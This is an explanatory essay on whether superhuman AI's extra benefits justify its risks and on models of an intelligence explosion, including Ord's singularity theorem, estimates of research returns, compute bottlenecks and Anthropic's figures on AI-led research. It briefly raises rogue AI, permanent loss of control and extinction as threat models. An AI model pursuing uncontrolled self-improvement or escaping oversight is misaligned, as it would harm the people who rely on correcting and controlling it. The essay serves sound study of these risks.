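A commenter on the forum post lists ways around the delays. A superintelligence could run trillions of experiments on tissue in tiny chips, test treatments on short-lived worms or on zebrafish that develop cancer within weeks, and perhaps simulate the body from its atoms up. The post's writer replies that this builds "assumption on top of assumption", and that biology has no simple laws from which to simulate a body. The commenter is unsure about the timing, and wants people to pause before superintelligence anyway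 because it would be dangerous.

The sceptic seems right that curing everything within a few years is very unlikely. It is much harder to rule out that a superhuman AI would find shortcuts over several decades, so superhuman AI probably offers some chance of benefits that ordinary AI doesn't. But the money spent on trying to build it could be used in other ways. That spending is now hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the post's writer estimates that moving it into longevity research would increase that field's funding at least a hundredfold.

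### Only the additional benefits count

Benefits that ordinary AI would produce anyway are no reason to accept the risk of building transformative AI. The forecaster gives large benefits a 0.3 chance without transformative AI and a 0.7 chance with it. If the benefits are the same size in both cases, building it adds 0.4, and she should weigh that gain, rather than the full 0.7, against the 0.1 chance of catastrophe. If she came to think that ordinary AI had a 0.6 chance of delivering the same benefits, the gain would shrink to 0.1, no bigger than the added risk, even though the chance of large benefits with transformative AI would still be 0.7.

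Suppose a narrow system would lead to an Alzheimer's drug by 2040, and transformative AI would lead to one by 2035. The additional benefit of transformative AI is having the drug five years earlier. That is a great deal for the people who would otherwise develop the disease in those years, but it is much less than the whole value of a cure. People who defend rapid progress by listing everything AI might cure usually overlook this difference. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), accepts such a delay and says it may be worthwhile to slow down and "find the cure for cancer a bit later".

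Subtracting the benefits ordinary AI could provide from those of transformative AI doesn't always favour stopping. If ending ageing requires superhuman AI, that whole benefit remains after the subtraction. Someone optimistic about ordinary AI therefore has less to gain from transformative AI than someone who expects ordinary AI to disappoint, so the two could agree on every danger and still make different choices.

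### Serious harm without an explosion

The table at the start of this section was unfair to the pessimists, because it allowed benefits without transformative AI but no harms. Suppose the forecaster adds a 0.05 chance of serious harm if transformative AI never arrives. With a 10% chance of arrival, her probability of harm rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.055, and the ratio falls from 34 to 1 to about 6 to 1. With a 50% chance of arrival it falls from 10 to 1 to about 7 to 1. (These harms may be smaller than extinction, just as the added benefits may be smaller than an end to disease.)

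Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, mass surveillance, job losses, inequality and the erosion of democracy become far more important than a machine takeover. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they concede that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A new drug has to pass trials, and a hospital has to approve it and train its staff, but nobody has to approve a cyberattack. So the delays that slow the benefits of ordinary AI may slow its misuse much less.

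Attackers also face delays. Making a biological weapon takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that a chatbot can't supply. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen those barriers, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Tristan Harris, president of the Center for Humane Technology, goes further in *Ending the AI Arms Race*, episode 214 of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He argues that the downsides of AI can undermine the upsides, but "the upsides can't prevent the downside". His example is an AI that solves cancer, which does nothing to stop another AI from going rogue.

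Harris is right about his own example. A cure for cancer is no use to an extinct species, and it doesn't protect people from a system they can't control. But his claim is too strong, because many harms don't undo the benefits. A woman cured of cancer is still cured if she loses her job to a machine or lives under constant surveillance. Even if humanity later went extinct, people would have benefited from the cure while they lived.

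Some benefits also prevent harm. An AI that finds a flaw in a hospital's software lets the hospital fix it before a criminal gets in. Faster vaccine development would reduce deaths from an engineered virus. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws, and that defenders, who had the same tools and deeper access to their own systems, ended up more secure. They admit that the change was painful, as teenagers took down major websites, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

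Harris's asymmetry holds only in that people can make a missed breakthrough later, but they can't recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. This difference doesn't show how likely those outcomes are, but it does make the order of events important, because a defence only helps if it is in place before the attack. For example, DNA companies need to be screening their orders before anyone releases a model that can design a dangerous virus.

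## How could AI that improves AI lead to an explosion?

How long people have to put a defence in place depends partly on how fast AI improves once AI is doing the improving. An explosion requires improvements to keep coming at shorter and shorter intervals. Whether they do depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes. School algebra is enough to follow most of the arguments about both.

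### Software, chip design and chip factories

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops in its essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, produces better training data or gets better performance from a finished model. In the chip design loop, AI does the research that companies such as Nvidia and TSMC do now, and the better chips allow more capable AI. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, and the extra chips help train AI that designs better robots.

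| Loop | Main delay | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | A trillionfold |
| Chip design | Adapting factories and printing new chips (many months) | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The last column gives Forethought's very rough estimates of how far each loop could raise "effective compute" before it meets physical limits. In this measure, doubling the efficiency of software counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

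Software is the fastest loop because it doesn't require building anything physical. Adjusting a model after its main training takes less than three months. AI will probably also take over software research first, since AI companies can record their own researchers at work and train AI on the records. Chip engineers work for other companies, often pass their skills from master to apprentice, and have to test their ideas on physical objects. Factory work needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

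If the software loop is too weak to speed up on its own, the chip loops could still produce an explosion later. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so Forethought thinks a loop that includes the factories is very likely to accelerate eventually. But it would start slowly, and people would see the factories being built.

### Solomonoff's infinity

Twenty years after Good's paper, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) quantified the loop for hardware rather than software. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who studied the mathematics of learning from data, noted that the price of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones, the workforce has doubled, so the price halves every two years.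 Cheaper computing then buys more artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper still.

When he solved his equations, the number of scientists became infinite on a definite date, which depended on the budget. If a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, as many artificial scientists as there were human ones, the date was 4.62 years away. With a tenth of that budget it was 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting the budget by 99% made the wait less than five times as long, because the growth in the number of scientists came mostly from falling prices.

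Toby Ord gives a simpler version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose computing speed takes two years to double, and AI researchers running on the faster chips then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … gets ever closer to 4 without passing it, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. On a graph, computing speed climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line at year four, called a vertical asymptote. In this literature, a "singularity" just means that a curve has such a line.

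Solomonoff expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, not infinite growth. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid before that point is reached. He thought even hundredfold growth would be a shock, comparable to presenting people with relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and large computers in a single year.

A more serious weakness than the infinity is his model's assumption that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast, with improvements never getting harder to find. But as Ord points out, keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate has taken more and more labour and money.

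### The standard model

Most recent models of the loop allow for both problems. They borrow an equation from a theory of economic growth that Jones, the economist who wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, in this case the quality of AI software. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

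The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort, since researchers working at the same time sometimes have the same idea or get in each other's way. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them multiplies the rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. People can discover each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which turns the rate of progress into percentage growth:

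percentage growth = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, percentage growth falls by about a quarter each time A doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. If software that is twice as good runs twice as many researchers, L rises in step with A, so A can take its place in the equation:

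rate of progress = k × A^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

(The new constant, k, includes the number of chips.) Dividing by A again gives percentage growth of k × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows, and if the two are equal, growth is exponential, with every doubling taking the same time. The loop is weaker while people still do part of the research, but it strengthens as AI takes over more tasks, as Chan and colleagues note, because each software advance then speeds up a larger share of the work.

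Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration in terms of r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The two exponents determine r. If the number of human researchers doubles, L^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, so growth speeds up. But further improvements get harder as A rises, and growth returns to its old rate once A^β has also risen by a factor of 2^λ, which takes λ/β doublings of A. If research effort keeps doubling at regular intervals, software therefore settles into λ/β doublings per interval. Cumulative effort ends up doubling at the same intervals, so r = λ/β.

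Researchers can therefore estimate r from history without knowing λ or β separately. Epoch AI explains that if software has improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns are high enough for the loop to accelerate once AI does the research.

The condition that p is above 1 is the same as the condition that r is above 1:

1 + λ − β > 1 means λ > β, which means λ/β > 1

Ord uses the letter r for what is called p above, which can cause confusion. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r in the sense of returns to research effort is 1.5, but Ord's r is 1.2. One exceeds 1 exactly when the other does, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but using one r in a formula meant for the other gives the wrong speed.

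### Two cases

With those values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of software quality multiplies percentage growth by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 and so on. As in Ord's simple example, the times add up to a finite total, 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months, so software in the model becomes infinitely good in a little under eight years.

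With the two values swapped, so that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, giving 12 months, then 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2. Software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

| Improvement since the start | Time taken, λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | Next doubling takes | Time taken, λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 46 months | 6 months | 81 months | 2 years |
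| 1,024-fold | 70 months | 3 months | 20 years | 4 years |
| About 33,000-fold | 81 months | 6 weeks | 47 years | 8 years |
| About a millionfold | 87 months | 3 weeks | 101 years | 16 years |

A modest change in two numbers that nobody can observe directly determines whether a millionfold improvement takes about seven years or a century. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, which is one reason informed people disagree about an explosion. People inside the process would also struggle to tell the two cases apart at first. The second doubling takes 10.4 months in the fast case and 13.8 in the slow one, and ordinary bad luck with a training run could hide that difference.

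The infinity at 93 months isn't a forecast, and Ord doubts that anybody in the field believes in it. He compares the curve to exponential population growth, which fits well until something such as overcrowding flattens it. But even if software improvement has a limit, growth may follow the curve until shortly before the asymptote. Forethought's rough ceiling for software is a trillionfold improvement, or about 40 doublings. In the accelerating case, software reaches that ceiling about 11 days before the asymptote, when it is doubling every day and a half. That pace is hard to believe if training a model still takes weeks.

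### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth models that include AI research often produce a singularity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating software research fully and research in other sectors by only 5% leads to a singularity within six years.

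Ord's paper, published in August 2026, is largely about whether to take such asymptotes seriously. In the standard model, growth that is faster than exponential requires p to be above 1, which always produces an asymptote. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. Suppose that the rate of progress is proportional to A × log A instead of A^p. Each doubling of A then *adds* a fixed amount to percentage growth, because log A rises by the same amount each time. In the standard model with p above 1, each doubling *multiplies* percentage growth by a fixed factor, and only this multiplication makes growth accelerate enough to produce an asymptote.

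If A starts at 2 and first doubles in 12 months, this new equation squares it every year. A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes 4 billion after five years. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, so it grows faster than exponentially, but it is still finite on any date.

Such growth could happen if AI researchers learned a little from one another. A would be the number of researchers, and each one's output would rise with the logarithm of that number. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting a "singularity", preferred this equation because he couldn't see how infinite knowledge would come from a finite world. Ord thinks only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth outside that range.

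Growth without an asymptote can be faster for years than growth with one. After five years, the example that squares every year has improved about two billionfold, while the accelerating case with λ = 0.6, which would reach infinity at 93 months, has improved about 180-fold.

### The time it takes to go around the loop

Ord's more important objection is that real feedback happens in steps. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound has to travel back to the microphone before the volume can rise again. At 30 metres, each step would last about a tenth of a second. The standard model instead treats every tiny improvement as feeding back immediately. That works when the steps are short, but in AI research they can last months or years.

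Ord calls the time a step takes its generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It varies widely between the loops. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task, in seconds. But repeatedly rewriting the scaffold would probably stop helping quite soon if the model inside it stayed the same.

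Suppose every round of improvement takes at least a week. Then at most 52 rounds fit into a year. Each round makes the AI better by a finite amount, so the total improvement by the end of that year, or any later year, is also finite, even if every round squares the previous level. The same is true for any fixed minimum round length, even a second. Such a minimum therefore rules out a vertical asymptote, where the AI would become infinitely good in a finite time.

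Ord's singularity theorem states exactly what an asymptote needs when progress comes in steps. There are two conditions, and both have to hold:

- The rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, and it is the same puzzle as the Greek philosopher Zeno's runner, who has to cover infinitely many ever-smaller distances to finish a race.
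- The improvements add up to more than any limit, given enough rounds.

Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on), their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however much each round adds to A. If they take 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, halving each time, all the rounds together take only 24 months, and there is an asymptote at that point even if each round adds just one point to A.

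Generation time is easily confused with doubling time, which also falls when each round achieves more. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first doubles the quality of the software, the second multiplies it by four and the third by sixteen. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to about three weeks, while the generation time stays at three months. There can't be an asymptote unless the generation time falls too.

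### How short could a round become?

The obvious obstacle to an explosion driven by software is the time it takes to train new models. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that training a leading model takes three months. Developers could shorten this by accepting smaller improvements in each model. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model, they can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in about half the time.

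The note's central guess is that software must double about five times before the pace of improvement doubles, which happens to match the accelerating case with λ = 0.6. To double the speed of the whole loop, developers also have to halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling of software. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

A separate calculation in the same note gives a much larger delay from retraining. It assumes that AI takes over the research suddenly, when training still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Under one set of assumptions, the modelled software level reaches infinity in about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. If training runs initially take 30 days instead, the 16 months falls to 10. Forethought, which describes the work as rough, concludes that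 an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training gets much shorter beforehand or AI finds large improvements that need no retraining.

The 16 months are still the time to an infinity. Ord expects the shortening to stop well before that, at some minimum length that nobody can reduce. He describes four phases that might follow one another:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at roughly the familiar pace.
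2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. If each one still improves the AI by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. The AI approaches some limit on its abilities, and the curve flattens.

If the minimum time per round were one week and each round improved AI by 10%, AI would improve about 140-fold every year in the third phase. This growth would be exponential rather than the vertical line that Ord's argument rules out, but people living through it might not notice the difference.

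### Without the asymptote

Ord says his result doesn't make self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup never grew, a decade of progress would happen every year. The curve would have the same shape as before, but companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to react to each new ability.

Ord's analysis is more reassuring about how far an explosion would go. He lists several places where it might stop long before the limits of intelligence, though discussions of the subject sometimes assume it would continue until a machine made no mistakes and knew almost everything. For example, neural networks may be far from the best possible design, and an AI can't learn skills for which no good training data exists. An explosion that stopped early might be less dangerous, but it might also fail to produce the cures.

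The standard model is also less about intelligence than its use in this debate suggests. A measures how efficiently software uses chips, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour. Ord thinks this probably understates what could happen, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But a huge number of mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would, so Tadepalli adds a separate condition that the range of research tasks AI can do must grow quickly enough.

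Some measures of AI could even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite if the system's score rises from, say, 99% to 100%. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long a task takes a skilled human, is somewhat similar. Ord notes that an AI with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's tests perfectly, but might still be poor at learning new things or having original ideas.

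Measurements can't settle in advance whether AI progress will have a vertical asymptote. Suppose AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Someone using the standard model would conclude that it is heading for an asymptote, but Ord shows that it would never reach one if this pattern continued forever. Whether there is an asymptote depends on the whole future of the curve, and faster growth later can make up for slow growth now. Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 as some evidence against it.

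For anyone trying to prepare, the speed of the next few rounds of improvement matters much more than the date when growth would mathematically become infinite. Companies can measure how long each round takes, and Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report it, especially for the two main stages of training. A fall from three months to three weeks would be a useful warning, regardless of how growth continued afterwards.

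## Why do informed people disagree about an intelligence explosion?

People who accept the standard growth model can still disagree about whether an explosion will happen, because nobody knows r, the returns to research effort, very precisely. The model also leaves out things that could slow research, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. Some people also doubt that an equation fitted to past research applies to machines that do research to improve themselves.

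### Do improvements get harder to find too quickly?

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. They compared how fast software improved in each field with how fast the number of people publishing papers in it grew. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, above the threshold of 1 at which a fully automated loop would accelerate. But only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

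Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would speed up. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Better software currently halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, progress would become ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings, which would take about 17 months. This assumes that AI does all the research, that r stays the same and that nothing else slows progress.

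Models of this kind usually cap λ at 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. This calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17. So two people can agree on r and still differ by about a factor of two on how much warning there would be.

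Chan and colleagues list several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. The estimates cover years when computing power grew enormously, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much bigger gains in large training runs than in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r might be lower than estimated. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and they treat a brilliant researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones. Accounting for either would raise the estimate. The number of people publishing papers is also a crude measure of research effort, since language models have borrowed ideas from computer vision and other fields.

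Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, though they admit that the data are limited. Their conclusion is reasonable for language models, but the intervals for the other two fields easily allow the opposite conclusion.

### Could millions of AI researchers manage with the same chips?

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems. (Its chips can produce roughly 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day, and a system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day.) The company would then have thousands of times as many researchers as it has now, all sharing the same chips for experiments.

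Whether a shortage of chips would hold back research depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits the speed of research, however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. A company would do that if it could easily substitute one for the other, and the paper estimated the elasticity at 2.58.

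Whitfill and Wu got the opposite answer when they counted experiments close in size to the largest models instead of computing power itself. The largest models had grown so much that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

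Neither figure is very reliable. Both come from the same 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had only one report comparing research spending with training spending, from OpenAI in 2024, and they applied its one-to-three ratio to every company and year. In the version that counts large experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed.

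Tom Davidson replies to the whole objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The version he answers uses this formula for the pace of progress:

pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the amount of computing power and L is the amount of research labour. Both start at 1. A negative ρ (rho) corresponds to an elasticity below 1. In that case, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the pace can never exceed 2^(1/|ρ|) times its starting level.

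| ρ | Fastest possible progress with today's chips |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's pace |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 0 | no limit |

Epoch AI suggested a ρ of about −0.4, taken from a study of American manufacturing. That value would limit progress to six times today's pace, which Davidson finds implausible. He argues that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop the failing ones early and improve every part of the software, and that manufacturing has no real equivalent. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this range on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept the low limit.

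His best argument is historical. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments the world can run near the size of the largest models has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and it didn't. That is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against 0.7 or 0.8, because companies hired many researchers over the same years, who could have partly made up for the lost experiments.

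Even an elasticity of exactly 1 might stop an explosion. There is then no fixed limit on speed, but labour counts only for its share of the research effort. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing accounts for about two thirds of that effort, in which case r has to be divided by three. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

Limited computing power seems to be the best reason to doubt an explosion driven by software alone. Davidson still estimates a 10–40% chance of an explosion, and expects a shortage of chips to matter mostly in the late stages. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed.

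### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

AI companies are also running short of training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can work around this shortage by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that pass a check. Some AI research works the same way, since an agent can change training code and measure whether the resulting model is better.

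Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a dispute between Davidson and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, about the rest of the research. Reed points out that good researchers know much that nobody has written down, such as how to choose a promising direction or keep a huge computing cluster running. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their job, Reed thinks that collecting enough recordings would take months, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that delays like this would add several years to the process.

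Davidson answers that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so it must be possible to learn from far less data than AI needs now. He expects automated researchers to find out how. His example is good evidence that such a method exists, but not that anyone would find it within months. By the end of the exchange, the two sides differ mainly over timing. One expects the necessary breakthroughs within months of automation, while the other expects them to take anywhere from five years to twenty or more.

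Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, made a related case in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He described AI research as messy work that depends on exploring data and following hunches. While building a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of examples about following instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find that a system could not have reached by steadily raising a score. Lambert also expected people and AI to do research together for the next few years, but that expectation now looks weaker than his point about luck.

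Tasks that AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would be only ten times as fast. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that human review of code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The usual reply is that AI will take over those tasks as well, and the growth model by Davidson and colleagues allows an explosion if automation spreads quickly enough. But Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow research.

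They also found no direct evidence on whether long training runs would block an explosion, or on how far developers could get by improving existing models instead.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

In the standard model, enough mediocre researchers can match an excellent one. Tadepalli rejects this assumption and in October 2026 published a model that divides AI progress into two parts.

Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If it grows too slowly, the tasks left to people hold back everything else. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each chip on the tasks it can already do. If it grows too slowly, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and both values must be above 1 for an explosion, meaning here that progress keeps accelerating with no extra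 chips or human researchers.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency by comparing two growth rates. The work AI can do per chip has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the research staff of leading companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these rates on the logarithmic scale the model uses is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

The estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Judging by how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After an allowance for how much the remaining human tasks slow down the others, the estimated returns on capability are 3.45.

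Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range that covers the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Returns on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion happened in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in the last 7% neither did. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and the data are too poor to support a precise estimate.

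Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, and its central estimate is so close to the threshold that a 6% cut would rule out an explosion in the model. It is also the input on which the sources disagree most:

| What the source measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on hard science questions, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold |
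| Computing power needed to train a language model of fixed quality | 2.7-fold |
| Computing power needed to train an image classifier of fixed quality | 2.5-fold |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.09-fold |

The last row comes from researchers who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it depended on models getting bigger. The rest was only about 2.6-fold over the whole period. If 2.6-fold is the right figure to use when the number of chips stays fixed, the returns on efficiency are about 0.1 and there is no explosion, whereas the 3.2-fold figure gives returns of about 1.4.

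Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

Some of what the model omits would lower the 49%, and some would raise it. The model leaves out the chips used in experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied can't occur in it. But AI also never takes over all of the research in the model, and an AI with better judgement than any human about what to study counts only as a more efficient one. The data also cover different periods, since the staff figures go back to late 2022 and the best efficiency figures run from April 2024 to November 2025.

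### How much of the research does AI do already?

The most detailed figures, including the 26% for August, come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The company rates its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, and none of it was fully autonomous.

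To produce these ratings, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then examined how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. It isn't ideal for a company to use its own product to evaluate that product, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the method.

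Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company still didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Part of the explanation is that researchers do much more than write code. If someone who spends 40% of the week programming no longer has to do any, they can do at most 1.7 times as much of everything else. AI also makes code so easy to produce that people ask for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves. For that reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in 2025 that AI could write 90% of the code while making engineers less than twice as productive.

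More productive staff don't speed up AI progress by the same factor either, because they still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an Anthropic estimate that overall progress would double only if the boost to its staff were roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. The post estimates that speeding up human work fivefold would be enough, and says the AI Futures Project's model implies about eightfold. These estimates differ largely because of the same disagreement about chips, since a smaller boost would be enough to double progress if researchers could get by with fewer experiments.

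Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are still too small for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that full recursive self-improvement hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable.

### Mechanisms or precedents?

Better measurements could settle much of the dispute about chips and efficiency, but they would do less to settle an older dispute that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky is a writer on AI risk who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Hanson is an economist at George Mason University.

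Yudkowsky reasoned from how self-improvement would work and saw little point in extrapolating from earlier growth. Evolution produced human brains, but those brains didn't then redesign evolution. Scientists have improved their tools and methods while thinking with much the same brains as their ancestors. An AI that could improve its own thinking process could use each improvement to help make the next. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny adjustment determines whether a chain reaction dies out or keeps growing. He thought a single project might go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful in weeks or even hours.

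Hanson distrusted arguments built on concepts that nobody had tested against many past cases. He started from economic history, where farming and then industry each made growth much faster. Both spread widely because innovators traded with and copied one another, and most progress came from many small improvements. He expected AI to need a vast stock of knowledge too, more than any one team could build.

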